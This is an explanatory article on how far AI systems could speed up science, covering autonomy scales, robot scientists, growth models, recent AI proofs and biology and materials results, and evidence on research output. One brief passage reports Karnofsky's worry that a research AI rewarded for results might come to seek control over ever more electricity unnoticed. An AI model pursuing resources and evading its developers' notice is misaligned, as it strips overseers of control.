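# Automated research and scientific progress: how far AI could speed up science, and when that would be beneficial

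## What is automated research, and how is scientific progress measured?

Automated research is research in which AI systems, with or without robots, do tasks that human researchers used to do. These tasks range from single steps, such as predicting the shape of a protein, to whole projects, from the initial question to the written result. Computers have done scientists' arithmetic since the 1940s, and robots have moved samples in laboratories for decades. AI systems now also do parts of the reasoning. They propose hypotheses, choose experiments to test them and interpret the data. Economists trace most long-run growth in income to new ideas, so how much research machines can do affects how fast living standards rise. People who study the subject disagree about how much AI could speed up science and whether a large speed-up would be beneficial.

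### Degrees of automation

Claims about automated research often fail to distinguish between three degrees of automation. A *research tool* does one task on request. AlphaFold, which predicts a protein's three-dimensional structure from its amino acid sequence, is a research tool because a biologist decides which protein to study and what to do with the prediction. A *supervised agent* runs a project, or a long part of one, under a human who sets the goal and judges the result. *Full automation* would mean a system that does every step a human researcher would, including choosing the problem.

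Published scales make finer distinctions. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) defines six levels, from software that performs only the calculations and searches someone explicitly requests (level 0) to a system that identifies important problems, creates new concepts and methods, and carries out long programmes without human intervention (level 5). *From AI for Science to Agentic Science* (2025) describes the supervised agent as a research assistant. People supply the hypothesis, and the agent chooses a sequence of actions that serves the goal, then returns control to the scientist.

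The same system can be at different levels on different scales. The AI Scientist is a 2024 system that generates research ideas, runs the experiments, writes the paper and reviews it. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) rates it L4, the top level, which means that it feeds its results back into its next step. *AutoResearch AI* (2026) rates it L2 on a scale that also ends at L4, because a human still has to decide whether the findings hold. The first scale is based on how well a system links the steps together, and the second on who makes the final decision on validation. Validation is testing whether a proposed result is true, by proof, computation, experiment or trial. A computer may check a short formal proof in seconds, while a clinical trial can take years.

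The breadth of a system's work and the amount of human supervision it gets also vary separately. Of the 24 runnable systems in *Autonomous Research Agents*, 21 had at least one disclosed point where a human steps in. One of the other three, Proactive Reviewer, only reviews papers. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* points out that people may closely supervise a very capable system for safety or legal reasons, so low autonomy is weak evidence of low ability.

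*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) quotes figures from Anthropic, the leading AI developer that makes the Claude models, on its use of AI in its own AI R&D (research and development aimed at building better AI). Claude "leads" 26% of that work, AI at least "collaborates" on more than 90% of it, and Claude works fully autonomously in no part that the company measured. By its own account, Anthropic was therefore relying on supervised agents.

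Some steps in research are harder to automate than others. In *Automating the Practice of Science*, Musslick, Bartlett and colleagues (2024) name four sources of difficulty: scattered or untrustworthy inputs, heavy computation, demanding hardware requirements, and goals that people cannot state precisely enough for a machine. Choosing a research question is hard to automate because it draws on scattered or untrustworthy inputs such as colleagues' opinions, news and funding announcements. The choice also depends on what a society wants from its science, which is a reason to keep people involved even where a machine could choose.

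### From Good's machine to PASTA

The most quoted account of machines doing research comes from I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on wartime codebreaking. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human in all intellectual activities. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still, and Good expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow. He wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. His argument covers only research on the machines themselves. It doesn't establish how quickly such a machine could find a cancer drug, which would also need testing on patients.

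Programs of the 1960s and 1970s did isolated pieces of scientific reasoning. DENDRAL, at Stanford, worked out chemical structures from mass-spectrometer data, but it could not run experiments. In 2005, a team at Aberystwyth University in Wales put into service a robotic laboratory called Adam, which was about the size of an office cubicle and could run experiments. The team announced Adam's discoveries in 2009.

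Adam studied "orphan" enzymes in baker's yeast, which are enzymes the yeast was known to make although nobody had found the gene responsible. Its software included a logical model of yeast metabolism. For each orphan enzyme, it looked up genes that encode the same enzyme in other organisms, searched the yeast genome for similar sequences, and treated each match as a hypothesis. Robot arms then grew yeast strains that lacked the candidate gene, with and without the relevant nutrients, while plate readers estimated growth from how much light passed through the cultures. Statistical software tested whether the differences supported the hypothesis. Adam could start about 1,000 experiments a day, and it prioritised those likely to eliminate competing hypotheses at the lowest cost.

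Sparkes, Aubrey and colleagues (2010) report in *Towards Robot Scientists for autonomous scientific discovery* that Adam generated 20 hypotheses about 13 enzymes and confirmed 12 of the hypotheses with high confidence. The team repeated part of the work by hand and confirmed that three genes encode the same enzyme, which may settle a 50-year-old puzzle. Accounts differ on how much of Adam's work was new. One of Adam's builders counts 12 conclusions as new to science in Scientific American's *Rise of the Robo Scientists*. Wang and Barabási (2020) say in *Meet Adam, the “Scientist” Who Never Sleeps* that six of the 12 were already in the literature but missing from Adam's incomplete database. They call the novelty modest because the answers were implicit in how people had set up the problem.

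Adam also drew an unsafe conclusion from an experiment that went as planned. Yeast without the gene YIL033C grew as the hypothesis predicted, so the software counted the hypothesis as confirmed. But that gene helps to regulate metabolism in another way, which Adam's model left out and which could produce the same growth pattern. Adam also broke down frequently and needed a technician. Given these limits, it looks like a supervised agent that ran an unusually complete research loop within one narrow problem.

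Holden Karnofsky, then a head of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, proposed a broader definition in 2021. *Forecasting Transformative AI, Part 1* uses the term PASTA, short for "Process for Automating Scientific and Technological Advancement", to mean AI that can automate essentially all the human activities needed to speed up science and technology. PASTA could be one system or many, and it need not match people at everything else they do. Karnofsky reasons that innovation is limited by the number of human minds, which grows slowly, while copies of an AI system have no such limit. AI systems could produce ideas for building more AI systems, which would then produce more ideas. The argument depends heavily on AI automating all of the needed activities. In *Weak point in “most important century”*, Karnofsky later identified the chance that AI automates only 99% of them as the argument's weakest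 point.

Karnofsky also worries about alignment, which means making an AI system pursue the aims its developers and users intend. A research system rewarded for results might instead come to seek, for example, control over ever more electricity, and its developers might not notice until the system was powerful.

### Output, progress and benefit

"Faster science" can mean more output, more progress or more benefit to people. Output is what researchers produce: papers, patents, data, candidate molecules. It is the easiest of the three to count and to inflate. Musslick and colleagues cite machine-learning methods that generated over 2.2 million proposals for new materials, all of which count as output even if nobody has made the material or found a use for it. Patents have at least passed an examiner, but Conversable Economist's *Is It Getting Harder for Research to Boost Productivity?* (2020)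 raises the possibility that firms also file them to ward off competitors. Economists have tried to identify the patents that matter by their text. Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find* describes a measure that counts a patent as a "breakthrough" if its wording differs from earlier patents and resembles later ones. The telephone and the typewriter score in the top 5%. Nobody can score a patent this way until the later ones exist, so the method is a poor guide to what AI systems produced last year.

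Progress means that knowledge or technology has improved, as when a theory explains more, a chip holds more transistors, or a field yields more maize. Single technologies often have natural units. For a whole economy, economists use total factor productivity, the part of growth in output that additional labour and capital do not account for. Both kinds of measure also reflect things other than invention. As Asterisk points out, if plant breeders develop better seed and farmers do not buy it, yields stall even though the research has gone well. Productivity figures may also miss much of the value of free online services. Theories have no accepted unit, and Musslick and colleagues stress that AI adds a complication, because a complex model may predict which materials are stable far better than any person can without helping scientists understand why. Such predictions are probably enough for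 engineering but may not be for basic science, where the aim is understanding.

The benefit of scientific progress is what people get out of it, usually longer and healthier lives or higher incomes. The common measures are death rates, years of life weighted by health, and GDP per person. Research affects these measures indirectly, and other things affect them too. Deaths from lung cancer, for example, fall when people stop smoking as well as when treatment improves. GDP per person is also an average, so it can rise while many people gain nothing. Ideas can benefit many people at once because they are "nonrival", a property Charles Jones (2022) explains in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*. A million workers need a million computers, but once somebody has written a spreadsheet program, they can all use it, provided they can afford it.

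How much AI can help depends on how progress is measured. In Benjamin Jones's model in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025), the outcome can be as narrow as the structure of one protein or as broad as a population's longevity, and each involves different research tasks. An AI system that has transformed work on protein structure may have done little for longevity.

### The idea production function

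Economists link research effort to progress with an idea production function. The version below descends from Charles Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*:

dA/dt = c·R^λ·A^φ

A is the progress already made, in practice a level of productivity or of some technology, and dA/dt is the rate at which A increases. R is research effort, the amount of thinking that goes into research, measured by the number of human researchers needed to do it. The constant c sets the scale.

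The exponent λ accounts for what economists call the "stepping on toes" effect. Researchers working at the same time duplicate one another's results or race for the same patent, so doubling their number may not double the rate of progress. There is no such loss when λ = 1, but when λ = 0.5, doubling R raises the rate by only about 41%, and a tenfold increase roughly triples it.

The exponent φ describes how past progress affects the next step. Above zero, earlier discoveries help researchers make new ones. Below zero, fishing out dominates, and each further advance takes more effort because the easier ones have been made. Growth is usually measured in percentages, however, and dividing both sides of the equation by A gives a growth rate of c·R^λ·A^(φ−1). For any φ below 1, that rate falls as A rises unless research effort rises too. So each extra transistor on a chip can get easier to add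 while each *doubling* gets harder. Earlier growth models had in effect set φ to 1, which implied that more researchers would bring permanently faster growth. Jones proposed a value below 1 because the record of the industrialised countries did not fit that prediction.

The best-known evidence comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020), which measures research productivity by dividing a technology's growth rate by the number of researchers working on it. Its leading example is Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years. That pace, about 35% a year, held steady for decades, but sustaining it came to require more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s, so research productivity in the field fell by about 7% a year. In the United States as a whole, research effort has grown about twentyfold since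 the 1930s, while productivity growth has, if anything, slowed. According to the paper's summary, quoted by Conversable Economist, the country must double its research effort every 13 years to keep income per person growing at a constant rate.

Charles Jones converts these findings into values of φ. Assuming λ = 1, φ is about −2 for the US economy and about 0.8 for Moore's law. Although chips are the standard example of ideas getting harder to find, they improved so much over the period that the extra effort per doubling was small, with about 15% more researchers needed to keep the same pace. For the US economy, each doubling of productivity requires about eight times as many researchers. Maize and soybeans require even larger increases.

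The main recent challenge concerns what A measures. Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026), in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, followed the patents of US firms over 45 years. Patents per unit of R&D rose on average, and firms that patented more still grew faster, by a fairly steady margin. The decline was in the growth that patents did not explain. Asterisk adds that breakthrough patents per R&D dollar have tripled since 1977, and concludes that markets have become worse at turning inventions into productivity. That is plausible, but the evidence does not settle it. The stock-market value of the average patent has fallen, which could mean that markets reward good inventions less or that the average patent now represents a smaller advance. Chip density is stronger evidence of fishing out because it measures the technology directly, although chips face physical limits that other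 fields may not. The φ of −2 for the whole economy is less reliable, since slow adoption would also lower it.

AI enters the formula through R. Suppose AI raised research effort tenfold once, and effort then stayed at that level. With λ = 1, progress would at first be ten times as fast. With the US value of φ, growth would return to its old rate once productivity had slightly more than doubled. With the value for Moore's law, that would happen only after the technology had improved 100,000-fold. A lasting acceleration in a field with strong fishing out therefore requires research effort to keep growing, as in Karnofsky's loop, and forecasts of a century of progress in a decade depend on how long that growth could continue. The calculation also treats research effort as a single quantity that AI can raise all at once. Benjamin Jones instead splits research into many tasks, some done by machines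 and some still done by people, and uses a bottleneck parameter, θ, for how strongly the slowest tasks limit overall progress.

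## What can AI research systems already do, and in which fields?

By late 2026, AI systems had proved some of the most famous conjectures in mathematics, in some cases with little human help. In biology and materials science, they mostly produced proposals that people or robots then had to test. Testing is much harder in those fields than in mathematics, because growing cells or heating powders can take days or weeks, and the results are often ambiguous.

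### Mathematics and computer science

Expert referees can spend years checking a long proof. Proof assistants, such as Lean, which dates from 2013, take over most of this work. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) explains that Lean reduces the need for repeated manual checking. The author writes every step in a programming language, and a small program called the kernel accepts the proof only if each step follows from earlier ones and from a few axioms. People still have to check that the statement in Lean matches the intended theorem.

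The Riemann hypothesis, posed in 1859, concerns where a function of complex numbers called the zeta function equals zero. If it holds, mathematicians can estimate very precisely how many primes there are up to a given size. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof that he and Claude had found. The proof also covers the generalised hypothesis for a family of related functions, the Dirichlet L-functions.

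Alpöge chose the problem and the line of attack. He had two ideas that worked together in a simplified setting, and he steered the search towards a comparable setting for the real problem. The argument is based on one by Stepanov, which settles a version of the hypothesis for functions instead of whole numbers. Stepanov's argument relies on multiplicity, roughly the number of times a function vanishes at the same point, and whole numbers have no obvious equivalent. Alpöge and Claude replaced it with a chain of "theta lifts", operations from an advanced branch of number theory that each mimic some multiplicity. Claude suggested how long the chain should be (√X, for a sum over numbers up to X), a suggestion Alpöge expected to astonish other mathematicians. Claude also did much of the technical work in areas where Alpöge says he has little expertise. The dated timeline begins on 6 October, about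 six weeks before the release. All of this is Alpöge's own account, and it doesn't show how far Claude would have got without a specialist who had been preparing for this problem since he was a student.

The proof came as 17 million lines of Lean code, without a conventional paper. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it on four grounds. Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, already contained a statement of the hypothesis that experts had vetted. Dozens of people compiled Alpöge's code without errors. Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem it proves is exactly Mathlib's statement. Several proof checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, accepted the proof, and two of them come with formal proofs that they cannot accept an invalid proof. Michael Rubinstein of the University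 of Waterloo separately checked all 175,187 files and reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that the theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms.

Mathematicians know that the proof is correct, but they do not yet understand it well. Claude's prose version ran to more than 250,000 pages, and Alpöge thought it too unreadable to post. On 25 November a group at Anthropic, again working with Claude, posted a Lean version of about 76,000 lines, which also passed every check. Rubinstein has drafted a 265-page guide for human readers with the help of three AI systems, but it still reduces the central inequality to 13 hypotheses that it does not prove. Mathematicians prize the problem partly because they expected a solution to require new mathematics that they could use elsewhere. According to Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved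 math's most famous problem*, the proof is still too long and rough for anyone to say whether it contains such mathematics.

Humans did less in the next major result. On 23 November, Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs that VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture that Leslie Valiant proposed in 1979. It compares two quantities that one can calculate from a square table of numbers with n rows. For the *permanent*, one picks an entry from each row so that no two share a column, multiplies the entries together, and adds up these products over all possible picks:

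perm(A) = Σ_σ a_{1,σ(1)} · a_{2,σ(2)} · … · a_{n,σ(n)}

The *determinant* is the same sum except that half of the products carry a minus sign. The signs make a shortcut possible, so a computer can find the determinant in a number of steps that grows only as a power of n. Valiant conjectured that the permanent has no such shortcut if only addition and multiplication are allowed. Anthropic's proof shows that the number of these operations must grow at least as fast as exp(b·(log n)^{4/3}) for some positive constant b. A power n^k equals exp(k·log n), and (log n)^{4/3} eventually overtakes k·log n however large k is, so no power of n is enough. OpenAI's bound is slightly weaker, with 5/4 in place of 4/3. The best known method takes about 2^n steps (Aaronson, 2026, *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*), so the number of steps actually needed is still uncertain within a wide range.

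Faisal (2026) reports in *Claude Claims a Proof of VP ≠ VNP, Valiant's 47-Year-Old Conjecture* that an internal Claude model found Anthropic's proof, wrote the 70-page paper and produced about 73,000 lines of Lean. Anthropic's researchers helped with the presentation, and no mathematician had checked the argument by hand when the company posted it. OpenAI's proof also came with Lean code. Aaronson considers this level of certainty well beyond what journals normally demand. In Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), Lance Fortnow ranks the result as the field's most important so far this year.

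People also understood this result much sooner. Within a week, *Understanding the VP ≠ VNP Proof* (Lowengrub, 2026) had reduced the argument to one theorem, which links the size of a calculation to how easily a network splits into balanced parts. The same geometric methods also established that the number of operations needed to multiply two n×n matrices grows roughly as n^{2.25}. At least in this case, the AI system had produced ideas that people could follow and that applied to more than one problem.

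These examples are all successes, so they are little help in estimating how often the systems fail. OpenAI's release of 6 October 2026 gives a better idea. The company posted 722 manuscripts by an internal model, with results on 372 problems. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that the model had attempted about 4,000 problems, so it produced results on about 9% of them. The share solved outright is probably lower, because some manuscripts report only partial progress. But the attempts required very little human work. Dent's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (2026) reports that most results came from a single prompt to a single AI agent.

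OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them, and that the other two used a construction from it. Three in 722 is a low rate, but it includes only errors found within a day. Lean would reject a step with the wrong sign, so the risk is mainly in results that nobody has formalised.

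Some computer scientists still check an AI's work themselves. In November 2026 Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song published a faster method for finding a minimum spanning tree, the cheapest set of links that connects every point in a network. Researchers had sought for decades a method that, like this one, makes no random choices and takes time that grows only in proportion to the size of the network. In a passage that Aaronson quotes, the three credit the main ideas entirely to an AI model, with "minimal human intellectual intervention". They verified the argument and then simplified it.

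### Theoretical physics

Theoretical physicists also work with pen and paper, but they have no equivalent of Lean in everyday use. To test a model, researchers usually compare its answer with one that an expert has already worked out. *TheoPhysEval*, published by Chandra and colleagues in October 2026, did this with 50 unpublished research calculations, each with a definite final answer, that would typically take a leading expert up to about a day. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got 49 right, for less than $3 each on average.

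Several of the model's answers looked wrong at first but turned out to be right, and the mistakes were in the experts' solutions. That makes the score more impressive, but it also means that validation took more expert time than simply comparing the two sets of answers would have. The test covers one part of a physicist's work. People had already chosen the questions and stated them precisely, and a theory that passes every calculation check may still disagree with experiment.

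### Biology

Google DeepMind's Co-Scientist, which Gottweis and colleagues introduced in *Towards an AI co-scientist* in February 2025, automates the part of biology that comes before the experiment. A scientist describes a research goal in ordinary language. Several copies of a language model, each with its own instructions, then work on it in rounds. A "generation" agent searches the literature and drafts hypotheses, partly by simulating debates between experts. A "reflection" agent reviews the drafts for errors and novelty. A "ranking" agent compares hypotheses in pairs and gives each an Elo rating, the kind that chess players have. If hypothesis A has rating R_A and hypothesis B has R_B, A's expected score against B is

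1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

A hypothesis gains many points for beating a higher-rated rival and few for beating a lower-rated one. An "evolution" agent combines or rewrites the leading hypotheses, and a "meta-review" agent passes on recurring criticisms to the next round. The tournament involves no experiments, so a high rating means that a language model found the hypothesis convincing. The developers found that higher-rated answers to a set of difficult science questions were more often correct, but those questions had known answers, and the system is meant for questions that don't.

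The best-known test of Co-Scientist came from José Penadés, a microbiologist at Imperial College London. His team studied pieces of DNA that spread between bacteria and can carry genes for antibiotic resistance. The puzzle was why they turn up in many different species. The team had found, but not yet published, that the DNA builds its own protein shell and attaches tails from various viruses, which let it enter different hosts. Given a short description of the puzzle, Co-Scientist took two days to produce a list of hypotheses with this explanation at the top.

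The team's decade of work, which news reports contrasted with those two days, included the experiments that established the answer. Co-Scientist did not do those experiments. It also had access to a 2023 paper by the same group on related DNA that steals viral tails, New Scientist reported. Penadés told the magazine that the pieces of the answer were already in print and that the system had put them together. This is still useful, since biologists often miss connections between papers, but it is weaker evidence that the system can find an answer when the literature contains few clues.

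Gary Peltz, a geneticist at Stanford University, ran a test in which nobody knew the answer beforehand. He asked Co-Scientist for existing drugs that might treat liver fibrosis, a build-up of scar tissue. The system's suggestions led to three drugs, and Peltz picked two more. The laboratory tried all five on organoids, small clumps of human liver tissue grown in a dish. Two of the system's three drugs reduced the scarring, and neither of Peltz's did. The comparison is too small to show that the system chooses better than an expert. If two of the five drugs worked, both would be among the system's three 30% of the time by chance. Both drugs are worth following up, although neither has yet been shown to work against fibrosis in patients.

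Robin, from the San Francisco non-profit FutureHouse, also interprets experimental results and uses them to choose the next experiment. Ghareeb and colleagues described it in May 2025 and applied it to dry age-related macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness. Robin read the literature, proposed helping certain cells at the back of the eye to clear away waste, and suggested drugs and a laboratory test for them. People did all of the bench work. Robin analysed the data, found that one type of drug had worked, and requested a follow-up experiment on which genes the drug affected. In the next round it picked out ripasudil, which doctors in Japan already prescribe for glaucoma. The project took about two and a half months. Robin's conclusion is based on experiments on cells in a dish.

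Some biological searches can start without lab work because the data already exist. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that biologists adapted for editing genes. Computers can compare DNA sequences quickly, so the agents could check many candidates. The agents could not tell from the sequences alone what the enzymes do, and this was still unknown in early October.

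Researchers also disputed who had found the enzyme system first. Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, told CNN that it was "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. Mestre did not allege deliberate copying and thought it more likely that people had guided the search to a greater extent than Anthropic suggested. Anthropic told The New York Times that it does not train Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team cannot see them. If Mestre is right about the overlap, the enzyme system is probably real, since two groups found it, but Claude's part in finding it may be smaller than it first seemed. A full record of the prompts and searches would help settle how much Claude contributed.

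### Materials and chemistry

Musslick and colleagues mention 2.2 million machine-generated proposals for materials. The proposals cost little to produce, but making even one of the materials takes precursors, a furnace and a way to identify the product. An automated laboratory connects these steps in a loop, as Adam did for yeast genetics, so that each measurement helps the software pick the next experiment.

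The A-Lab at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California plans and runs experiments to make inorganic powders. For each target material, software trained on published recipes suggests ingredients and a temperature. Robots mix the powders, heat them and place the product in an X-ray diffractometer, which records a pattern that depends on the arrangement of atoms. Another program uses the pattern to estimate how much of the target is present. If the yield is below half, the software tries a different recipe, avoiding reactions that proved unproductive in earlier attempts. In *Nature* in 2023, Szymanski and colleagues reported that the A-Lab had made 41 of its 58 targets in 17 days. Most of the failures involved reactions that were too slow, a problem that better planning alone may not fix.

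The loop was weakest at validation. In a 2024 paper in *PRX Energy*, Leeman and colleagues re-examined the X-ray data and concluded that the A-Lab had made no new materials. Atoms of similar size can swap places in a crystal, so a supposedly new, ordered compound may be a disordered one that chemists already know. The A-Lab's software often could not tell the two apart. The A-Lab's developers replied that they had aimed to show what an autonomous laboratory could do, and accepted that a human expert could analyse the X-ray patterns better. Their robots ran many syntheses with little help, but the reported count of 41 new materials is not a reliable measure of discovery.

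Automated laboratories do better when the goal is a number that an instrument can measure directly. At the University of Liverpool, Burger and colleagues put a robot arm on a wheeled base and let it use an ordinary laboratory's equipment. In eight days in 2020, it ran 688 experiments on mixtures that use light to release hydrogen from water, and found one about six times as active as those it started with. An instrument measured the hydrogen, and the search software needed no theory of why a mixture worked. In February 2026, OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported a larger project, in which GPT-5 designed more than 36,000 reaction mixtures for making a protein outside living cells. Ginkgo's robots ran the reactions, though people still prepared and loaded the chemicals. The cost of producing the protein fell by about 40%.

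The equipment is expensive and inflexible. A mobile robot like Liverpool's costs more than $100,000, and a group must program and test each procedure before the robot can repeat it. This is worthwhile for hundreds of similar experiments, but makes little sense for an experiment that a chemist will do twice or one in which every step depends on what the last product looked like. Sticky powders, blocked tubes and materials that react with air can also stop a run until a person steps in.

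### Where results come fastest

Across these fields, AI systems have made the most progress where they can check a candidate answer easily and often. They can then make thousands of attempts and discard the failures, and developers can train them on problems that a computer can mark. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who predicts that the methods behind the Riemann proof should make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test". Williams thinks this ability may not extend far beyond mathematics and coding. Results in biology and materials are compatible with both views, because systems there get so few definite tests.

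AI systems can fail to solve a problem even when a solution would be easy to check. OpenAI's model had no results on about nine in ten of the problems it tried, although a correct proof of any of them could have been checked in the same way. P ≠ NP, a better-known conjecture related to VP ≠ VNP, is also still open.

AlphaFold fits the pattern less obviously. Structure prediction was one of the first great successes of AI in science, even though finding a protein's structure in the laboratory can take months or years. AlphaFold's developers could train and test it without running a single new experiment because biologists had deposited about 170,000 structures in a public archive over five decades. The pattern therefore depends on how easy it is to check results when the system is learning. Few fields have an archive like that. Chemists, for example, seldom publish their failed syntheses,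 so a system that learns from their papers has few examples of what does not work.

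## Has science as a whole sped up?

By late 2026, many scientists said that AI saved them hours every week, and researchers were posting papers online at about twice the rate of two years earlier. Neither fact shows that knowledge is growing faster, because the saved hours may go into work that then waits for a slower step, and a paper may add little knowledge. The clearest signs of faster progress come from mathematics and AI R&D, where researchers can test many ideas on a computer.

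### Time saved on tasks

The most detailed evidence on tasks comes from *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech, a group that studies the economics of computing. It draws on about 15 million exchanges with Google's Gemini models, an inventory of more than 2,600 specialised models like AlphaFold, and a survey of 637 researchers in the United States and Britain. Nearly half of the researchers used AI every day. On average they reported saving just under 7 hours a week, most of which they put back into research.

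As a rough estimate, if AI saves a researcher 7 hours in a 40-hour week, they can do the same work in 33 hours, and about 21% more in a full week. In the idea production function, that is a 21% rise in research effort. Progress would then be 21% faster if λ = 1, and 10% faster if λ = 0.5.

Even that is probably too generous, because AI does not save time evenly across the steps of research. In the survey, 44% said that their bottleneck had moved towards experiments and validation, and 41% had a growing backlog of untested hypotheses. A laboratory that can test ten hypotheses a month gains nothing from having twenty to choose from, unless it also gets better at picking the good ones. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* also reports that AI has been less help at the laboratory bench. Researchers also spend substantial time checking AI output, which Campus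 Technology's *AI's Productivity Gains in Science Tempered by Time Spent Validating Outputs* (2026) describes as offsetting some of the gain.

The team recruited the survey's respondents online, and people who like AI may have been more willing to take part. Most of the study's contributors also work at Google, which sells the tools in question. That is a reason for caution about the 7 hours, but less so about the backlog, because reporting one does little to promote the tools.

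The larger problem is that people are poor judges of their own speed. In early 2025 METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, ran an experiment with experienced programmers, randomly allowing AI on some tasks and forbidding it on others. The programmers took 19% longer with AI, but METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) notes that they felt faster. AI tools have improved greatly since then, and METR believes that programmers now do save time. It tried to repeat the experiment but could not establish how much time they save, partly because some programmers no longer wanted to do tasks without AI. The old result is therefore weak evidence about current tools, but it is still a good reason to distrust estimates of hours saved.

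Records of what scientists ask AI to do avoid that problem, though they measure use, not speed. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) analysed more than half a million messages from 1,819 academic scientists who use OpenAI's ChatGPT. Reading and writing made up over half of the average scientist's scientific messages. Scientists followed up about a third of their requests by asking for a clarification, check or revision, and did so more often when the task required more expertise. Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026) similarly draws on 207,000 research sessions.

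The OpenAI study also found that almost 98% of the scientists surveyed expected AI to speed up discovery in their field. This figure is based on forecasts about a hypothetical case. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Survey Finds 97.6% of Respondents Expect AI to Speed Discovery* (2026), the survey asked 250 people to imagine a discovery that would take ten years without AI and to estimate how long it would take with AI.

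### Papers and submissions

The largest study of scientists' output appeared in *Nature* in January 2026. Hao, Xu and colleagues, in *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus*, examined 41.3 million papers in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology, published between 1980 and 2025. Nobody could read that many papers to see which ones used AI, so the team trained a language model to decide from titles and abstracts. They compared its decisions with those of human experts, using a common measure of accuracy:

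F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of flagged papers that really used AI, and recall is the share of papers using AI that the model flagged. The model's score, which combines the two, was 0.875. If precision and recall were equal, about one in eight flagged papers would not have used AI, and the model would have missed about one in eight papers that did.

According to the Australian news agency AAP, the model flagged 310,957 papers, less than 1% of the total. Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers as those who did not and received 4.85 times as many citations. They also began leading research teams more than a year earlier.

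These ratios do not show that AI tripled anyone's output. Scientists in large, well-funded groups publish more anyway, and they can more easily afford the computers and specialists that AI work needs. The way users are counted may also raise the ratios, because if one paper with AI is enough to count someone as a user, people who write many papers have more chances to be counted. Comparing scientists at the same career stage and in the same field would remove some of these differences, but not differences in ambition or money.

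The study is also mostly about an earlier kind of AI. *AI has supercharged scientists—but may have shrunk science* (Zhao, 2026) points out that the study counts any type of AI, back to early machine learning. It would count a chemist who trained a neural network on spectra in 2012 as a user, but probably not one who had ChatGPT draft a paper in 2024, since abstracts rarely mention such help.

Its finding about science as a whole is less favourable to AI. The team used another language model to map papers in an abstract space, with papers on similar topics close together. Sets of papers that used AI covered a 4.63% narrower range of topics than comparable sets that did not. Scientists building on the same AI paper also engaged with one another's work 22% less. One plausible reason is that AI works best where data are plentiful, so it draws people towards questions that are already heavily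 studied. The narrowing is small, and it too is a correlation, but the Google survey, which used a different method, also found researchers leaning towards safer questions.

Better evidence on cause comes from following the same people over time. In *Scientific production in the era of large language models* (2025), Kusumegi and colleagues looked for signs of AI writing in the abstracts of preprints, papers that researchers post online before peer review. After such signs appeared, authors posted about a third more papers on arXiv, the main preprint site for physics, mathematics and computer science, and over 50% more on two sites for biology and the social sciences. Authors may start using AI when they have more to write, so even this design does not isolate AI's effect. An increase of a third to a half is much more believable than a threefold one. The study also found that polished prose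 was no longer a sign of good work. Among papers with AI writing, those with more complex language were less likely to be published.

Monthly submissions to arXiv roughly doubled between September 2016 and September 2024, from 9,869 to 20,569, then nearly doubled again in the next two years. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, gives the figure for September 2026 as 40,363, along with almost 9,000 support tickets for staff and volunteer moderators. From 1 October, arXiv limited each submitter to two papers a month as a stopgap while it improves its moderation. Submissions still reached a record 42,152 in October, according to *Times Higher Education*.

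The cap may be easy to avoid. The astronomy blogger telescoper (2026) notes that it applies only to the person who submits a paper, so members of a large collaboration can take turns submitting. Avasthi (2026) objects that the cap ties the amount of science on record to the time that volunteers can spare. That is a fair description, but it also implies that moderation had become a bottleneck. AI tools explain only part of the doubling. Submissions to the site's AI category grew more than sixfold in two years, and some of that growth must come from more people working on AI.

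The evidence should not include a 2024 study of AI in a materials laboratory by Aidan Toner-Rodgers, then a doctoral student at MIT. Economists and journalists cited it widely, and it once seemed to settle the question, but in May 2025 MIT announced that it had no confidence in the paper's data, and arXiv withdrew it.

### Does more output bring more progress?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, argue in their 2025 essay *Could AI slow science?* that science as a whole may not have sped up. The number of papers published each year has grown enormously over the past century, yet by most measures progress has held steady or slowed. They call this the production–progress paradox. If a shortage of papers had been holding science back, this growth should have sped it up. They conclude that something else is the constraint, and that a technology for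 producing papers faster will not relieve it.

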